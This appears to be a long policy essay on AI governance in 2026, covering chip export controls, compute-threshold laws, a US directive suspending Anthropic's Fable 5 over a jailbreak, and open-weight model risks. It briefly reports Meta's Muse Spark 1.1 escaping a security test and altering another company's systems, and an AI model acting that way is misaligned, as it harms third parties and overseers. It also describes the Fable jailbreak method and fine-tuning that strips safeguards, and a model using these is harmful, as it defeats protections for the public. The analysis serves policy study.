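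In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and, according to BIS, a new control on the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure which requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reports concerns that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. BIS (2026) replied in guidance dated 31 May that any company with a Chinese parent had needed a licence all along.

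Policy on direct sales had meanwhile loosened. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the conditions include testing by an independent American laboratory, proof that American buyers have enough chips, and checks on who will use the chips remotely.

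Renting chips was a larger gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not legally bring to China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, put billions of dollars of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

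### The rule of 19 November 2026

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule on supplying advanced chips to data centres outside the United States. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

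An H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need about seven months for the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and nearly seven years for that of OpenAI's GPT-5. That is enough computing power for ordinary business use and for training smaller models, but not for keeping up with frontier developers.

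Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an eligible American company. The rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

One remaining gap is that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill on remote access, and that Senate proposals would track chips after export and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on equipment for Chinese chipmakers.

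### How many chips are smuggled

Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip and its share of the cooling needs about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips.

Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. China records imports by where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them, so servers made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia count as trade between the two only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, so the gap alone proves little. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos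 and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

Given the trade data, large-scale smuggling is very likely. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is less certain because it depends partly on private data that the firm sells to subscribers. Enforcement has been slow. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The rule on remote access came seventeen months after that.

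### Effects on Chinese developers

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier during four years of export controls, partly by using rented chips and distillation. Both are becoming harder to use, so the developers' progress so far does not necessarily mean that the controls do not work.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One source blamed this partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's improving defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The sources are anonymous, and a company that is running late has a reason to blame the US government,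 but The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* gives a similar picture.

By a rough calculation, a longer interval between releases would increase the average gap with the closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro started about two months behind them, and its gap widens daily until a successor appears. The average gap is five months with a release every six months (two months plus half of six) and eight months with a release every twelve. This assumes that each new model starts two months behind, which may be optimistic with less computing power, and that no other company narrows the gap between releases.

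Chinese companies can also respond by using chips more efficiently. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, on 23 November, and says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size.

### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. The draft also lists methods for designing three-dimensional AI chips.

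China's proposal covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Foreigners could therefore keep using Chinese models hosted in China and downloading those already published, but a company would need permission to install a restricted model in a foreign data centre.

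Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports the official position that the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country. Public comment closed on 15 November. A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) said that exporters must register immediately, even for exports already under way, and that most controls are not bans. Registration could matter more than the bans because it shows the ministry who is exporting what.

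### Laws that depend on training compute

Legislators in Europe and the United States have also used compute to decide which developers have extra duties. A developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run before starting it, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies these duties.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
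|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for developers that have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
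| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

These laws mostly make developers disclose what they are doing, though the European one also requires them to reduce the risks. None of them requires a licence to train a model. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the two American laws may not last in their present form.

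At the rate used above and $2 an hour for an H100, 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $14 million and 10<sup>26</sup> cost about $140 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is above the European threshold but below the American one. By the same arithmetic, training Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below both thresholds.

As algorithms and data improve, dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold. At the 1.9-fold yearly improvement that Patel and Han's experiments imply, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over three and a half years. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because they let more companies exceed the threshold. If operations per dollar grow 1.49-fold a year, the cost of 10<sup>26</sup> operations will fall from $140 million to under $30 million in four years, and the law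 will start to cover developers who are far from the frontier.

A legislature can correct only one of these errors by changing the threshold. Raising it keeps the law focused on the leaders but leaves more models of a given ability unregulated. Lowering it covers those models, along with a growing number of harmless ones. Distillation adds to the problem, because the compute used to train the original model may not count towards the copy's total.

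The laws allow for some of this. The Commission can change the European threshold, and can classify a model below it as a systemic risk based on other evidence. California's technology department must recommend updates every year. The revenue test in the American laws also exempts small companies that cross the compute threshold only because chips have become cheap. Compute is therefore a reasonably good way to decide whose models to examine first, provided someone then tests them.

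### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos had powerful hacking abilities, so the company limited who could use it. Fable, which was open to the public, was built on Mythos with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. That evening the company disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

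CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the government did not order a general shutdown. But an email address and a payment card do not show a customer's nationality, and an American firm with one account may have foreign staff. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that Anthropic could not reliably apply the restriction in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

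The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. By its account, the method was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though it expected somebody eventually would. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general standard, stop almost all new releases. Most of what outsiders know about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, because the government published no evidence of its own.

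Reactions to the order varied. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who found it "cartoonish" to favour selling advanced chips to China while denying America's best models to the British. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon. Others suspected the order was a punishment, because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March.

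### Was the directive legal?

The government did not say which law it was using. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent these "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but it had never before extended one to every foreigner in the world.

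The directive was also hard to reconcile with earlier policy on software. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS had long advised companies that letting foreigners use a program on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it or receive any code. Fable's users never received a copy of the model. The government's power over weapons-related activities may apply even without an export, but to use that power it would have had to explain how finding flaws in software helps anyone build such a weapon.

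Negotiation ended the suspension. On 27 June Anthropic announced that the government would let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The decision followed what Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, describes as a review of the security concerns. Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July.

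According to MeriTalk, Anthropic agreed to add filters for harmful hacking requests, which at first also diverted some routine programming work to an older model. It also promised the government access to new models before release, information about jailbreaks and misuse, and resources for joint safety research, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. These measures may well be sensible, but no statute required them, and the government obtained them just after shutting down the company's main product.

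### Hosted models as a control point

Within hours, the directive cut off everyone who used Fable. Nobody could recall centrifuges, pathogens or published software that fast. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on digital goods have done far worse than controls on physical ones, and Girnus pointed to the failed restrictions on encryption. That history applies to software people can copy, such as PGP, which users had on their own computers. Fable's users had only a connection to it.

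Hosting also allows finer control than a shutdown. A developer can refuse particular requests, close suspicious accounts and give trusted customers more access. OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts against distillation are examples, and according to The Business Times they have already slowed a Chinese competitor. Such controls require the host to monitor customers' activity. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and accepts that it has lost some goodwill by doing so.

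Restricting a hosted model limits access only to abilities that users cannot get elsewhere. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the directive did very little to keep foreigners from the abilities that worried the government, but it blocked a great deal of ordinary use. Even when no other model has a new hacking ability, AISI's estimate of how far downloadable models lag in computer security suggests that a government restricting it has perhaps half a year before one of them offers something similar.

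### Who decides

Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model that eventually harms millions of people, and no law requires anyone else's approval.

The June directive put a government check on that power, but the check was nearly as concentrated. One department imposed it through a private letter, without publishing a standard or publicly explaining its decision. A company that can lose its main product this way has good reason to avoid quarrels with the administration, including over how the armed forces use AI. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".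 Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only one-off private orders to use.

Control over chip rules can also shift between parts of the government. BIS normally drafts them and asks other departments to comment, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this to mean that the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end". Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to protect relations with China. If so, the Commerce Department spent months delaying limits on the chips that Fable's main rival was renting, although it had cut off Fable in an evening.

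### An international agency for AI

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for governing AI, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed something similar. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that such proposals often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control agreements let rival powers check that each is keeping its promises, as when American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases.

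An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would inspect data centres in countries that had agreed not to train certain models. In return, those countries would get access to chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises civilian nuclear technology. The offer would appeal more to the Gulf states or Brazil than to China, which makes some of its own chips, or to a government content with models it can download. Limiting the leading AI countries would require an agreement more like arms control, mainly between the United States and China.

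Critics would rather build on existing institutions. AI Frontiers favours standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications, along with the agencies that already regulate medicines, loans and weapons. Klyman and Piliero argue that governments cannot control who has AI, so they should limit their own uses of it. Their precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous naval manoeuvres rather than the ships themselves. These proposals suit capabilities that have already spread, but they would do little about a company or government secretly training a much more dangerous model.

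### Checking what a data centre is doing

Verification would start with a register of advanced chips. Few factories make them, so an agency could record each chip at the source and later check serial numbers during site inspections. A chip could also confirm its rough location by answering a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip appear farther from the server.

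Inspectors would then need to know what the chips had computed. One proposal is for developers to save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random, repeat the calculation on a machine they trust and see whether the results match. They also compare the total work declared with what the chips could have done in the time, much as IAEA inspectors compare a plant's plutonium with its records:

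*compute unaccounted for = capacity of the chips × time − work declared and checked*

Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5 per cent of the work done by Colossus 2, the largest known cluster, to rule out a hidden training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. About 8,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, could complete such a run in a year, and they would provide only half of one per cent of the cluster's computing power. The IAEA has used 8 kilograms as its significant quantity of plutonium for decades, but the amount of computing power that matters would keep shrinking. If training becomes 1.9 times as efficient each year, then four years from now about 600 H100s could achieve the same result in a year.

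A register started now would also miss the chips whose location is already unknown. If around a million restricted chips have reached China, they could fill more than a hundred clusters of 8,000 chips each. This problem would shrink over several years as the chips aged, provided that the smuggling stopped.

Much of a data centre's work is for customers, who will not want inspectors to read their data, and developers will not want rivals to learn their methods. Another article in AI Frontiers proposes giving human auditors comprehensive access to the major American and Chinese companies instead of relying on new technology. Auditors could begin sooner and would understand what they saw, but they would see far more of what companies and governments want to hide, and they could not visit sites they had not been told about.

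Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and expect the same for AI. They still want technical work to start before any agreement is in sight, and propose that nuclear and AI verification experts share what they know. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites to compare their methods. Their governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990.

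## Open-weight models and preparing for spread

An inspector can visit the data centre where a developer trained a model, but not every computer that runs a published copy. About six companies, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of models that trail the best closed models by only months. Governments can try to limit what these companies publish, prepare for everyone having these models, or do some of each.

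### What publication changes

A company that hosts a model can see what customers ask, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in one evening. It loses these powers once it publishes the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, fits on one large hard drive, and anyone who has it can copy it for someone else.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Late in training, developers adjust a model's weights so that it refuses dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can undo this with a little more training. In 2023 researchers did so with a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says it sometimes takes only minutes. He describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus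 and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The 2025 laboratory trial showed that getting such an answer does not mean a beginner could use it.

MacCarthy points out that extra training can strip the safeguards from closed models too. In 2023, researchers did this to GPT-3.5 by training it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for customers. But OpenAI could start checking what customers trained its model on and close their accounts, which a company can't do for a model whose weights it has published.

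A sturdier safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the British institute AISI left texts on dangerous biology out of a model's training data, and found that it took far more retraining to put the knowledge back. The model could still use such a text if someone pasted it into a question. The method is also less suited to hacking than to biology, because models learn to find software flaws mostly from ordinary programming.

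### Why many people want open weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that many technology companies signed in July, compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Scientists need the weights to study how a model works inside and to repeat an experiment after a company retires the hosted version. Any cloud company can offer a published model, so hosts have to compete on price. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records elsewhere.

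Open weights also free users from depending on a few firms and the governments that regulate them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American directive against Fable, and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware. According to Lawfare, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model of its own a day later, and a Japanese company promoted another as free from the risk of export controls. Lawfare calls all three releases responses to American policy. The advertising may have been a response, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train.

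Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and let other countries lead in open ones. This is a good argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against a rule for the few most dangerous models, since a hospital that wants to summarise its records rarely needs one of those. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and says his company, which sells closed models and would gain from a ban on open ones, has never asked for one.

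### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for stopping the spread. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The plan has three parts, all meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors".

The first part, compute security, would treat AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each chip and its buyer, and owners would report every resale. Chips could require regular authorisation to keep working, so a stolen one would shut down. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that these measures would reduce smuggling but not end it. They suggest that China might guard its own chips similarly, because no government gains when terrorists get hold of them. They compare this to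 American help in securing Russia's nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The second part, information security, means guarding weights against terrorist hackers and against employees who want to release them on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to keep out a superpower's spies, because that would take years and mean removing a large share of the researchers at American AI companies, many of whom are Chinese. They think that if a model could help make weapons of mass destruction, its public release would be more dangerous than its theft by a rival state, because terrorists could download it.

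The third part covers models that the public can use. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests and would filter questions and answers, but would let a virologist past the filters after verifying their identity. Government experts with access to classified weapons research would test the safeguards.

Publishing the weights would undo both the second and third parts. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international red line against releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent and as a sign that governments share an interest in stopping the spread of weapons nobody can control.

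A red line of this kind would at first have to bind only the few developers able to train such a model, so publication is a choke point too for as long as they remain few. But by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was already beating most expert virologists on a written test, and open-weight models have been less than a year behind. If that test sets the line, an open-weight model has probably already crossed it. Open-weight models might not yet have crossed a line based on what beginners can do in a laboratory with a model's help, so governments would have to agree on a test before they could agree on a ban.

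Compute security would be least effective against terrorists. A small group that wants to misuse a published model only has to run it, not train it, and can rent the chips by the hour.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner wrote her essay on nonproliferation as a reply to this plan. She does not object to its three parts as temporary measures, but thinks that trying to keep an ability scarce permanently would fail and would damage freedom, because the ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. She would treat the delay before it spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

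For computer security, she suggests teaching the operators of power grids and similar systems what to expect, building the best models' skills into ordinary defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. For biology, she lists screening DNA orders, vaccines and drugs that work against many germs, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better detection of outbreaks. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. She argues that holding back open releases for a while or forecasting dangerous abilities sooner can also lengthen the buffer.

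Some simple arithmetic shows how these options compare. Suppose that a defence takes *D* months to build and install, that people start work *W* months before the first model has the dangerous ability, and that the ability spreads *L* months after that model appears. The time during which attackers have the ability and defenders are not ready is then:

*exposed time = D − W − L*, or zero if that is negative

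With six months of warning and a six-month lag before the open release, a defence that takes six months is ready in time, but one that takes three years leaves people exposed for two years. Holding back the release by another six months would cut the exposure to a year and a half, and building the defence twice as fast would cut it to six months. Delaying the release by a month shortens the exposure as much as finishing the defence a month sooner, so much of Toner's disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is about which is easier to achieve.

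Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said in February that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so meaningfully. The main American response, compulsory screening of DNA orders for federal grant recipients, takes full effect in October 2027, 32 months after OpenAI's warning. The 2025 trial suggests that the warning was early, so the government may have been lucky to get more time than it had reason to expect.

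Toner admits that her strategy could fail. Someone might find a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several new dangers might also arrive at once. She does not claim that the strategy would help against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to those.

### Kapoor and Narayanan on the cost of control

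In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) are more hostile to controls. They accept limits on chip exports as a modest measure, but estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI by a few months at most. They argue that a government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and eventually what researchers may publish. They say anyone who proposes the first step should specify where to stop. They also warn that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat these controls, and would do more harm if nobody had prepared.

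Kapoor and Narayanan call a government action extraordinary to the extent that it responds to predicted harm, burdens people who have done nothing wrong, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The directive against Fable was extraordinary in all three ways.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. Programmers have long used "fuzzers", tools that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and these find far more flaws than a person could. Attackers could download them for free, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own code and paid for much of the work on the tools. Adjusting to internet worms was harder, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved.

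A few months can still be valuable, especially in computer security, where a company may be able to repair its software in that time. Even Kapoor and Narayanan agree that restricting access may help in the short run.

Resilience also requires more work from a government than a rule about releases. Such a rule has to reach a handful of companies, while preparing schools, hospitals and power grids means dealing with tens of thousands of organisations. American pollution law met its targets for most factory pipes but missed them for most farm runoff, and there is little reason to expect that protecting hospital computers will be easier than controlling farm runoff. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the federal government is bad at this kind of work. They want it to improve, which is the right aim but offers little protection in the meantime.

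Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weakest for biology. Amodei replies that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, whereas defending against it would take years even if all went well. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead act on later steps in making the weapon, by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. This is sensible, but it applies nonproliferation to DNA and relies on a choke point, as controls on AI do.

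### Where export controls can still act

The first American control on model weights, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, exempted any model that its developer had published. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the control applied to closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such a model to one customer in India, but not to publish it for anyone to download. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes the government's reason that the benefits of open models "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" allowed for a later change of policy, though the control is no longer in force.

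Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Before publication, the obvious chokepoints are the chips a developer trains on and the hosted models it learns from through distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports Anthropic's claim that its latest defences cut the amount of reasoning distillers could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. The company says the false alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, which could still affect up to a thousand innocent customers in every million.

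After a model's weights are published, a government can still regulate the websites that distribute them and the cloud companies that run them. MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety test and enforce the ban through firms such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In response to the objection that criminals would ignore the ban, he points out that gun control and copyright law don't stop every offender either.

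Copyright is a closer comparison than guns, because model weights, like films, can be copied in seconds. Copyright enforcement has made pirated films less convenient to get, but not scarce. Similar limits on models may be enough to reduce fraud, where the harm grows with the number of offenders, but one copy in the wrong hands could be enough to cause a pandemic. Cloud providers are a better target for enforcement than the websites that host the weights, because the largest models need more hardware than most people own. This advantage is temporary, because smaller models soon catch up.

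R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who has to look for it elsewhere. Much of what Congress is considering would do neither, because it covers only the government's own use of models. Zhou describes one bill that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models, and a Senate proposal that would bind the Defense Department and extend to models derived from Chinese ones. These measures might protect the government from hidden flaws in its own software, but they would not stop terrorists from getting the models. As of mid-October, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models from the commercial market.

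According to MacCarthy, the administration's voluntary programme for reviewing new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had not published the programme's framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If safety testing is worthwhile for models that a company can withdraw, it seems worthwhile for open-weight models too, since nobody can withdraw them after release.

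### Licences and free speech

A law that required a licence to publish weights would probably be challenged in an American court, as the encryption controls were. Rules that make people get permission before they speak are called "prior restraints", and courts find most of them unconstitutional. The licence requirement would be a prior restraint only if weights count as speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks the First Amendment mostly does not protect model weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights are billions of numbers that serve mainly as instructions to a machine. Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that a language model is a model of human expression and therefore close to "pure speech". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts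 to protect algorithms but not weights, yet they classify limits on open release as a prior restraint.

Rozenshtein's distinction seems sound for someone who only wants to run the model, but it is less convincing for researchers, who publish and study weights to learn how models work.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in 1965, when it struck down Maryland's system of film censorship. The Court said a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the law does not protect it. An AI regulator could work under similar rules. They would add some cost and delay, but they would prevent a repeat of June, when a private letter shut down a model without any published standard.

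### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to testers first, then offers it to the public through its own servers, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. OpenAI did something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach to open models, combined with better safeguards and preparation by society.

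The weights have to stay on the developer's machines during the early stages. In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download.

A period of hosted access can reveal problems that testing missed, if the developer waits long enough to hear about them. Meta offered its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 to customers on 9 July 2026, but did not disclose until 5 August that the model had got out of a security test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy reports that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and argues that this version should face the same tests.

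People disagree about how much evidence should be needed to stop a release. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* would block one only on extraordinary evidence, and only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. But a regulator can correct a mistaken delay by allowing the release later, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. That favours a short compulsory delay for the most capable models, with a fixed end date so that it does not become a ban.

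### Who should pay for misuse

The problems Steven Shavell identified with holding small, scattered users liable also apply to open-weight models. Most people who misuse a downloaded model could not pay for the harm, and victims would struggle to find them. A court could make the developer pay instead. But the developer cannot see or stop what users do, and an American victim who won a case against a Chinese company might never collect.

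Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can check its customers and cut them off, and it has assets worth suing for. Holding it liable for negligence would therefore make sense for fraud and ordinary hacking. It would not cover people who run a model on their own machines, because they have no host. Nor could any company pay for the damage from a pandemic, since Covid-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars.

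Developers do control whether to publish a model. Liability for releasing it without reasonable testing would apply to that decision, and a victim would not have to prove that the developer could have stopped a particular user.

### Beijing may restrict open weights first

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's government could do more than any other to slow their spread, but it has sent mixed signals. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable, and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance these goals. Nine days before the speech, according to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai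 to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, up to barring public release.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to regulate open-weight models at three levels. Companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. The export controls Beijing drafted in October fit this forecast, although they exempt technology that is already public. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models.

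China has reasons to keep publishing open models. Cheung and Wang argue that they help make up for its shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers something to design for. If China stopped, it would probably be to keep an advantage rather than to protect the world from terrorists, but foreigners would lose access to new Chinese models either way. They would still have the old ones, and Meta, Reflection and others could go on publishing.

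An agreement would have to include both countries. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers choose models from whichever country has the weakest safeguards. He proposes common rules for dangerous requests, shared information about people who make them, and a crisis hotline. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible, because China would suffer from an outbreak too.

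### From a model to a cyberattack

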